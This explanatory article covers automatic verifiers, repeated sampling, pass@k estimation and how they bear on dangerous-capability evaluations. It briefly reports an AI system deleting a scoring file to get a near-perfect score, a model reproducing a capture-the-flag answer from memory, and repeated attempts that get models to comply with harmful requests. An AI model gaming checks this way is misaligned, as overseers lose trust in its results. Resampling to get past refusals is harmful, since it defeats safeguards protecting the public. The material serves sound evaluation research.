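# Automatic verifiers, repeated attempts and the measurement of dangerous AI capabilities

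## Generators, automatic verifiers and dangerous-capability evaluations

An automatic verifier is a computer program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer without human judgement. Examples include test suites for software and proof checkers for mathematics. If an artificial intelligence (AI) model can try a problem many times, a verifier can discard the failures and keep a success, so even a model that is usually wrong on a single try can often produce a correct answer. Developers and governments test AI models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, and consult the results when they decide on release. These tests may understate what a patient user with a verifier could get from a model if they allow only one try, and may overstate it if they supply a verifier that nobody would have in practice.

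### Why the same model gives different answers

The generator is the model or agent that proposes candidate solutions. It is usually a large language model, which writes text in short units called tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A different early pick can lead to a different plan and final answer, so asking the same question ten times may produce ten different attempts, a few of them correct.

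Results vary more between attempts for agents than for bare models. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the simple example of a model with access to a calculator. Every command an agent runs returns a result that shapes the next command, so small differences add up over a long task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw the effect of this on a simulated computer network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to complete. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in at least one of ten attempts. Unless all ten succeeded, a single-attempt test could have recorded the model as failing.

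### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Variation between tries is only useful to someone who can tell which try worked. This is easy for some problems, such as Sudoku. A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place, and the solver fills the empty cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A program can check a finished grid almost instantly by looking at these 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the original digits have not changed. The program needs no method for solving Sudoku, and it does the same work for a hard puzzle as for an easy one. Finding the right grid takes much longer. A puzzle with 50 empty cells has 9<sup>50</sup> possible fillings, a number with 48 digits. A solver doesn't have to go through them all, because each correct digit rules out others, but it may still have to try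 and abandon many partial grids.

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei uses Sudoku as one of several examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. Other tasks are about equally hard to do and to check, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some solutions are harder to verify than to propose. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it does any good would take years.

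Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a programmer with good test cases can check a solution without reading the code. These aids differ from the Sudoku checker in a way that matters a great deal for safety testing. Anyone who has a Sudoku puzzle can have the checker too, because it needs only the rules, but an answer key exists only where somebody already knows the answer. The designer of a test knows the answer, unlike a person facing an unsolved problem.

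According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, made a similar point in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. For a model to practise a task, Karpathy writes, it must be possible to start a new attempt, to make many attempts efficiently, and to reward the good ones. Both are writing about training, but a verifier can also help a finished model whose abilities no longer change, and Karpathy's conditions carry over fairly well to that case. Repeated attempts need a resettable environment, meaning one that returns to its starting state after a failed try. A Sudoku grid can be reset with an eraser, but a physical experiment can't be reset once it has used up its only sample.

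A verifier loop is any procedure in which a generator produces candidates, a verifier checks them, and the system discards, keeps or revises them. In the simplest loop, the generator makes independent attempts until the verifier accepts one. In a more elaborate loop, the generator receives the verifier's output, such as a compiler error message, and uses it to repair its earlier work.

### Four kinds of verifier

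Two common kinds of automatic verifier are already in routine use. Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians pass model-written proofs through Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and that programmers run unit tests on model-written code. Cunningham predicts that language models will eventually check other kinds of document. A language model acting as judge can misread an argument much as the argument's author can, so it does not offer the same assurance as a program with fixed rules. The table therefore omits language-model judges.

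| Kind of verifier | What acceptance certifies | What a check costs | How it can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated axioms and definitions | Usually seconds or minutes of computing, more for very long proofs; someone must first write the claim in a formal language | The formal statement may differ from the claim people had in mind; the checker itself may, rarely, contain a bug |
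| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the inputs that the tests cover | Usually seconds or minutes to run; good tests take skilled labour to write | It accepts a program that fails on untested inputs, or rejects a correct one because a test is too narrow |
| Sandbox that registers an event | A specified event occurred in an isolated environment, such as a crash or the submission of a hidden piece of text | The time to start, run and reset the environment, from seconds to hours | The event may come about by an unintended route; the sandbox may differ from real systems |
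| Simulator or property predictor | A calculated or predicted value meets a chosen cut-off | A fraction of a second for a simple predictor, days for a detailed physical simulation | The value is an estimate and may be wrong, especially for candidates unlike those behind the predictor |

The four kinds of verifier give very different levels of assurance. A proof checker gives the most, since its acceptance establishes the claim, provided that the formal statement expresses that claim correctly. A property predictor gives the least, since its acceptance is only a reason to run an experiment, which may well fail to confirm the prediction. A loop built on a predictor can therefore run thousands of times in an afternoon without producing a single confirmed success.

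The word "sandbox" has two uses. Bengio and colleagues define sandboxing as restricting an AI system's ability to affect the outside world, for instance by cutting off internet access. A sandbox in that sense only contains the system, but it becomes a verifier when a program inside it detects a particular event. Cybersecurity tests often take this form, which is borrowed from "capture-the-flag" competitions, where human teams search for a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submit it for points. These tests are scored automatically by checking whether the submitted text matches the flag.

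A model can submit an answer that exactly matches the correct one without having the skill being tested. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe a case from earlier research in which a model submitted the correct flag without having interacted with the test environment. It had evidently reproduced the flag from its training data. The verifier was right to accept the flag, but this didn't show that the model had the skill the challenge was meant to measure. In another case they cite, the scoring program compared a system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, produced an empty output and received a nearly perfect score. Here the verifier was at fault, because it accepted a result that no person would have called a solution.

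### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, and its results inform decisions on release and safeguards. Testers usually cannot let the model do the harmful thing, so they use a set of tasks that stand in for it. Some evaluations score the model working alone, while others measure how much it helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without access to a model, and testers compare their success rates.

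Gekker and colleagues recommend that a tester start with the decision the test will inform, such as whether to allow a system's deployment, and then describe who might misuse the system and in what circumstances. The tester next identifies the abilities that would make a critical difference to such a person, and finally sets a capability threshold, the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. A usable threshold is reasonably easy to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and leaves experts little room to argue afterwards about whether a model has crossed it. In their worked example, which concerns insiders at critical infrastructure, the threshold is success at a specified attack task 10 percent of the time.

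Developers write such thresholds into documents that Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Many of the commitments in them have an if-then form: if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer applies certain safeguards or holds the model back. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached that capability, though they seldom rely on evaluations alone. Evaluation results can also shape the safeguards and the conditions of release, as GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, points out.

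*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers at Google DeepMind map each threshold to a measurable score. If a model stays below that score, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question and so needs no safeguards against that harm. The paper calls this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The inability argument depends on the tasks being good stand-ins for the harm and on the testers having brought out what the model can do. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put much more effort into the latter than they do.

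In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model in the company's category for abilities relating to known chemical and biological weapons, but not in the higher category for novel ones. This was partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had disqualified an earlier model from the higher category. Anthropic released it with added biological safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so, and therefore required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's judgement relies partly on what the model failed to do in tests, which could understate its abilities. OpenAI's judgement avoids that problem because it rests on an ability the model was found to have. However, a test that is too strict can lead to needless restrictions and,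 Gekker and colleagues warn, to a loss of trust in testing when a real danger appears.

### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out what a model can do. It includes better instructions, further training, a better scaffold and more computing time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model omits these conditions, it is only a claim about one testing configuration.

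The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes this concern a requirement for companies that sign it. They undertake to match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk, and the way people are likely to use the model. The Code mentions scaffolding, tools and "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while working on an answer, and it calls for budgets large enough to allow long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Its passage on elicitation does not name verifiers, but a compiler or a test suite is a tool, and an attacker who has one will presumably use it.

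Elicitation practice is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that some cybersecurity tests used flexible token limits, and that some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks used "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts is correct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider half marks for elicitation because its framework listed suitable techniques but did not connect them to how hard a real threat actor would try.

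The number of attempts allowed can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 percent of single attempts, well below the 10 percent threshold from the worked example. With four independent attempts, the same model has about an 11 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a user with a reliable verifier would know which attempt succeeded. Gekker and colleagues treat a cap on attempts as a legitimate part of a test's design, useful for adjusting difficulty or imitating the constraints that attackers face. Whether a particular cap is realistic depends on the attacker. Someone working on a copy of a program at home can fail many times with little consequence, while someone probing a live network may be noticed after the first mistake.

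Amplification is the gain in success from using a verifier loop instead of a single attempt, expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. If an evaluation reports single attempts, its score understates what the loop can achieve by that amount. If the evaluation already includes a loop, as when a test confirms correct flags during the run, the gap may be small or absent, but it is unclear whether an attacker would have anything equivalent to the flag. For any evaluation, the questions are therefore how far success with a verifier loop exceeds the reported score and whether the loop would be available outside the test.

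## How repeated attempts and filtering raise success rates

The advantage of the simplest verifier loop, which repeats independent attempts until one passes, follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

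1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If p is 1 percent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. With 300 attempts it is 95 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Chance of success on one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
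| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

When the probability p of success on each attempt is small, about 1/p attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and about 3/p attempts give 95 percent. A model that is ten times less likely to succeed on each attempt needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a small obstacle if each attempt costs a cent, but a large one if each takes a day in a laboratory. These figures assume that p stays the same and that no attempt affects another.

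### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems. Together they solved eight, so coverage rose from 13 percent with one attempt to 17 percent with two.

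An evaluator could measure pass@100 in the same way, by making 100 attempts at every task and counting the tasks with at least one success. The result would be noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier method to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. They made 200 attempts at each of 164 Python problems and ran unit tests on every attempt. If n is the number of attempts at a task and c is the number that passed, their estimate for that task is

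pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose that one attempt in ten passed and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 126 of them leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 50 percent. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

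Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is biased, meaning that it is wrong on average. Suppose p is 50 percent, so that the true pass@2 is 75 percent. An evaluator who makes two attempts will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives 0, 75 and 100 percent in these cases, for an average of 62.5 percent. The estimator gives 0, 100 and 100 percent, for an average of exactly 75 percent. Its one restriction is that n must be at least as large as k, so ten attempts per task cannot yield a direct estimate of pass@100.

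Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt and 70.2 percent with 100. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for single attempts and then makes many attempts at that setting will tend to underestimate the share of problems the model can solve.

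### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula applies to one task at a time. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex's single-attempt success rates were 90, 17 and 0.5 percent. With 100 attempts, at least one success is almost certain on the first two but only about 39 percent likely on the third.

Differences of this size make the average success rate a poor guide to coverage. Suppose that half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001. Pass@1 is about 25 percent, and using that average in the formula gives a pass@100 of nearly 100 percent. The true figure is about 55 percent, because 100 attempts solve practically all of the easier half but only about a tenth of the harder half. Even 1,000 attempts would raise coverage only to about 82 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the calculation from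 the average never underestimates coverage and is exact only if all the tasks are equally hard.

The same pass@1 of 25 percent could come from a benchmark on which every task has p = 0.25, where 100 attempts would solve nearly every task. A single-attempt score therefore doesn't show how much a user would gain from repeated attempts. Training a model on a verifier's verdicts can even raise its pass@1 while lowering its success rate over many attempts, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out. For example, a model might start with a 20 percent chance on every task and, after training, always solve 30 percent of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its pass@1 would rise from 20 to 30 percent, while its pass@256 would fall from almost 100 percent to 30. For this reason the paper reports coverage at several numbers of attempts, from 1 to 256.

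### AlphaCode and *Large Language Monkeys*

AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, was an early demonstration on a very large scale. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had their models write up to a million programs for each problem. The system ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99 percent of the programs overall, and all of them on roughly a tenth of the problems.

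Thousands of programs could remain after filtering, and competitions penalise wrong submissions, so the researchers limited the system to ten submissions per problem. To choose them, the system ran the remaining programs on extra inputs written by a second model and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest this works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

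On a set of validation problems, the best version of AlphaCode solved 21.0 percent with 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2 percent with 10,000, 31.8 percent with 100,000 and 34.2 percent with a million. The last tenfold increase added less than half as much as either of the first two. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model could match a weaker one with far fewer programs. In ten simulated contests against human programmers, AlphaCode's average rank was just below the middle of the field.

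In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect was general, using five benchmarks: two sets of mathematical word problems, a set of formal proofs in Lean, the CodeContests collection of competition problems published by Li and colleagues, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs reported in software projects. They made 10,000 attempts per problem on the first four and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange between the model and a set of editing tools. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, and the model saw neither its other attempts nor any feedback from the verifier.

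DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best published single-attempt result at the time was 43 percent, from a system that combined two stronger models. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, went from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. DeepSeek's success rate rose by about 40 percentage points, to 3.5 times its single-attempt level, while Gemma's rose by only 7 points, but to more than 300 times its single-attempt level. The same gain can therefore look large or small depending on whether it is reported in percentage points or as a ratio.

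Repeated attempts did not help on every task. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia research family, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. None of them solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, but on the MATH word problems, repetition raised the coverage of one of the smallest from 0.27 percent to 57 percent. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data included too little code. If so, the models had some mathematical ability that repeated attempts could draw on, but lacked a similar ability in programming.

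AlphaCode's figures and those of Brown and colleagues measure slightly different things. AlphaCode selected its ten submissions using only information that a human contestant would have. Brown and colleagues' 56 percent on SWE-bench Lite is coverage according to the benchmark's own tests, so it applies to a user who already has those tests and can run them on 250 attempts.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rates of newer models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 attempts at tasks such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository through typed commands. Tmax-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, rose from 55.1 to 84.0 percent on the easier of two benchmarks. That put it above the 72.8 percent that GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, achieved with one attempt. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B only matched GLM-5.2's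 single-attempt score of about 62 percent. With 32 attempts of its own, GLM-5.2 reached 92.0 percent on the easier benchmark, so repetition narrowed the gap between the two models there from about 18 points to 8. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 38 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier with ten attempts, equal to the score of the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

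### When many cheap attempts beat one expensive attempt

Whether repeating attempts is worthwhile depends on the price of each attempt. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite, giving each the same editing tools and using the developers' prices at the time.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Cost per attempt | Total cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | $10.80 | 29.6% |
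| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | $39 | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | $51 | 26.7% |

Five attempts with the cheap model solved more problems than one attempt with either of the others, at less than a third of the cost. The prices are long out of date, and the comparison counts only the cost of running the models, not the tests.

Whether a smaller or larger model solves more problems with the same amount of computing depends on the task. Brown and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, at equal amounts of computing. On both sets of word problems and on the formal proofs, the version with 8 billion parameters always had higher coverage than the version with 70 billion, because it could make many more attempts. On CodeContests, the larger version was almost always the better choice. According to the formula, if the small model uses a tenth as much computing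 per attempt, it has higher coverage on a hard task only if its p is more than about a tenth of the large model's. On problems that the small model can barely solve, its p may be far lower than that.

These comparisons mean that the strongest model on a single attempt may not be the most useful to a misuser with a fixed budget. Someone with a good verifier and plenty of time may do better with a weaker model that is cheap to run, or that they can run privately without a provider's monitoring.

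### Why benchmark averages rise slowly

On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, 1 − p. The chance of failure therefore falls exponentially. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that many of their coverage curves fitted the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a k<sup>b</sup>)

where exp is the exponential function and a and b are constants, both negative here, that depend on the model and the benchmark. With one attempt, coverage is exp(a), so a sets the starting point, while b sets how quickly coverage climbs towards 100 percent. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite results, 15.9 percent at one attempt and 56 percent at 250, has b of about −0.21. It gives 27 percent for five attempts, fairly close to the 29.6 percent in the cost comparison. The formula is only a description of the data, and some results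 depart from it, most visibly those of the smaller Llama model on formal proofs.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fast improvement on every task can produce slow improvement on average because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose, for example, that p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. Averaging (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> over all tasks gives 1/(k + 1) as the share still unsolved after k attempts, which is 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. On a single task with p = 0.5, by contrast, the chance of nine failures in a row is only 0.2 percent, and 99 failures in a row would practically never happen.

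The unsolved share, 1/(k + 1), is close to a power law, in which multiplying k by ten always divides the share by the same number. This happens because the model solves the easy tasks early and the hard ones remain. After k attempts, it has probably solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k, but probably not those whose p is well below it. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore mainly adds tasks with p between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, so the gain depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains. If each tenfold band of p holds about the same number of tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points, which is roughly what Li and colleagues saw with AlphaCode.

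Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large k, the shortfall in coverage shrinks in proportion to k<sup>−b</sup>, with b now a positive number, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so an observed power law implies this distribution of very hard tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the same law by rewriting the average in terms of the product of p and k. When b is small, progress requires many more attempts. Halving the unsolved share takes 2<sup>1/b</sup> times as many attempts, which is four times as many if b is 0.5 and 32 times as many if b is 0.2.

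The data support this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues examined Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to make several well-known models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. In the earlier study of harmful requests, the success rate for one model, a small version of Llama 3, had risen faster than a power law. That model complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it lacked the very hard cases that slow the rise in the average success rate.

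The paper suggests that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more willing to publish a neat curve. The exponent therefore depends on the set of tasks as much as on the model. For an attacker with one particular target, the p of that single task matters rather than the benchmark average. It may be high enough for a few dozen attempts to succeed, or too low for a million to be enough.

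### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

Evaluators can rarely make 10,000 attempts at every task, so they may want to estimate coverage at large k from a small number of attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual method, which fits a straight line to early results on logarithmic scales. The points on the line are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same attempts. The line also represents a power law, which may appear only at values of k that the evaluator has not reached. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve, to the spread of task difficulty and calculate coverage from it. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks, since these determine coverage at large k. With 10,000 attempts in total, their method predicted the results of 10,000 attempts at each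 task much more accurately than earlier methods did.

Any such forecast still rests on an assumption about tasks that the model has hardly ever solved. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that, apart from some exceptional cases, the pooled results of n attempts per task determine pass@k only for k up to n. Testing more tasks does not remove the problem. With one attempt per task, an evaluator learns only the average p, so they cannot distinguish a benchmark on which every task has p = 0.25 from one with the same average that mixes easy tasks with very hard ones.

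Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty using the records that Brown and colleagues had published. They considered an evaluator who has an unlimited supply of similar tasks but only 16 attempts at each, and who wants to estimate the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. The highest failure rate consistent with the data was about 1.5 times the lowest in one of four combinations of model and benchmark, and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. With 64 attempts per task, the range became narrow on the mathematics problems, so a moderate increase in attempts can greatly reduce the uncertainty. In one case, the beta method underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 under one way of treating the observed frequencies. A dangerous-capability evaluation that stops at ten attempts can report pass@10 with confidence, but a figure for 1,000 attempts would be a forecast that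 depends on its assumptions.

### Tasks that repetition cannot solve

If p is zero, every attempt fails. This may be true of the Pythia models on CodeContests, though a finite number of failures cannot prove that p is exactly zero. Even the much stronger Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems that Singh and Singh examined. If p were 0.03 percent on one of these problems, 10,000 attempts would have had a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success, so p is probably lower than that. The model may also have solved some of these problems without being credited, because Brown and colleagues found that the benchmark's tests reject certain correct programs.

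Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a check from October 2025 in which GPT-5 was given 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed to solve in 32 runs. It solved none of them. This ruled out the possibility that GPT-5 could solve many more problems with another hundred attempts, but the result applied only to GPT-5. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a hardest-tier problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of an old paper that the problem's author did not know about. Evaluators therefore need to repeat such checks with each new model.

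### Correlated attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the benchmark with p = 0.5 on half the tasks and p = 0.001 on the rest, a first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 25 percent chance of success. If ten attempts have already failed, the task almost certainly belongs to the harder half. The eleventh attempt therefore has only about a 0.15 percent chance, even though the failures have not made the task any harder.

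Bay and Yearick separate the effect of differences in difficulty from real dependence between attempts. In Brown and colleagues' published records for word problems, the correlation due to differences in difficulty was between about 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that all attempts at a problem succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick then looked for dependence within single problems in another data set, in which a small Llama model attempted 500 problems in five separate sessions, and found a correlation below 0.001. The formula for independent attempts was therefore a good approximation for each problem, as long as it used that problem's own success rate, p.

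This affects how an evaluator should divide a budget between problems and attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 attempts at one problem are worth only about two independent observations when estimating an average single-attempt score, so it is better to add more problems. Singh and Singh's result implies that estimating coverage at a large k requires many attempts at each problem. Measuring both requires a reasonable number of problems and of attempts at each one.

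Attempts become dependent in a stronger sense when one changes the conditions for the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures, because p may then rise during the run. p can also fall, for instance if a defender notices the first failure or a test environment does not reset properly. 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> can then be much too low or much too high.

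### Turning coverage into success

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. When unit tests or a proof checker can identify the correct attempt, higher coverage directly raises the success rate, apart from verifier errors. The MATH word problems have no such verifier. Brown and colleagues found that 10,000 attempts by the smaller Llama model included a correct answer for 98 percent of these problems, but the best of three automatic selection methods picked a correct answer for only 41 percent.

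## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and nothing else, but few verifiers are that accurate. For example, a crash detector may accept a false crash report. Such false acceptances matter most when correct answers are rare, because wrong candidates then greatly outnumber right ones.

### How often an accepted answer is correct

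Let p again be the chance that one attempt is correct. Let s be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability ps, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p is 1 percent and the verifier accepts every correct answer, so s = 1. In 10,000 attempts, about 100 answers will be correct and 9,900 wrong. If f is 2 percent, the verifier accepts the 100 correct answers along with 198 wrong ones, so only 34 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If f is 0.01 percent, it accepts about one wrong answer, and 99 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The table gives the share for other values, still with s = 1.

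| Chance of success on one attempt | f = 2% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.1% | 50% |

As a rule of thumb, a user can rely on an accepted answer only if the false-positive rate is well below p. A verifier that is good enough for a strong model may therefore be useless for a weak one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for training data filtered by a verifier, where wrong answers make up a larger share of those that pass when the model is weaker.

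The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, because further attempts add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. It does affect the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that a user who makes k attempts and picks one of the accepted answers at random succeeds with probability

(ps / q) × (1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>), where q = ps + (1 − p)f

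Taking the first accepted answer gives the same result. With p = 1 percent, s = 1 and f = 2 percent, the outcomes are as follows.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 66% | under 0.1% |

The faulty verifier lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point with ten attempts, but halves it with 100. Attempts beyond 100 barely raise the success rate. Small experiments can therefore overstate how well a verifier will work in a long search.

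Rejecting correct answers is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers only doubles the number of attempts needed. When f is above zero, such rejections also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example with f = 2 percent, cutting s from 1 to 0.5 reduces that share from 34 to 20 percent.

### Weak tests and weak models

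In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these effects on programming problems. They needed two sets of tests for each problem, one to serve as the fallible verifier and another to reveal its mistakes. HumanEval, the Python problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, and MBPP, a collection of simple programming tasks, both come with limited tests, but other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran the programs that passed the original tests on the thorough ones.

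Many of the programs that passed the original tests were faulty. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program wrongly converted decimals into whole numbers. The tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs could not handle an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of attempts using the original tests could bring them up to GPT-4o's level. Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor, but these were common: on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, fewer than 90 percent of accepted programs were correct. The thorough tests may miss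 some errors too, in which case the true gap is larger.

The models are long out of date, but that doesn't affect the argument, which depends on whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as free of false positives, so their limit does not apply to a weak model that writes formal proofs.

Iyengar used the same programs to measure the false-positive rate f and found that it rises with the model's ability. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. The two findings are compatible because a strong model also makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent. With these false-positive rates, about 12 percent of the weak model's accepted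 programs would be wrong, against 3 percent of the strong model's. Because a verifier's false-positive rate varies between models, evaluators need to measure it again for each new model.

### When further attempts do more harm than good

A user who submits a wrong answer may be worse off than one who submits nothing. Stroebl and colleagues scored each accepted program 1 if it was correct and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 if it was wrong. The score was 0 if no program passed. They then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score, without subtracting anything for the attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a large enough penalty, it was zero.

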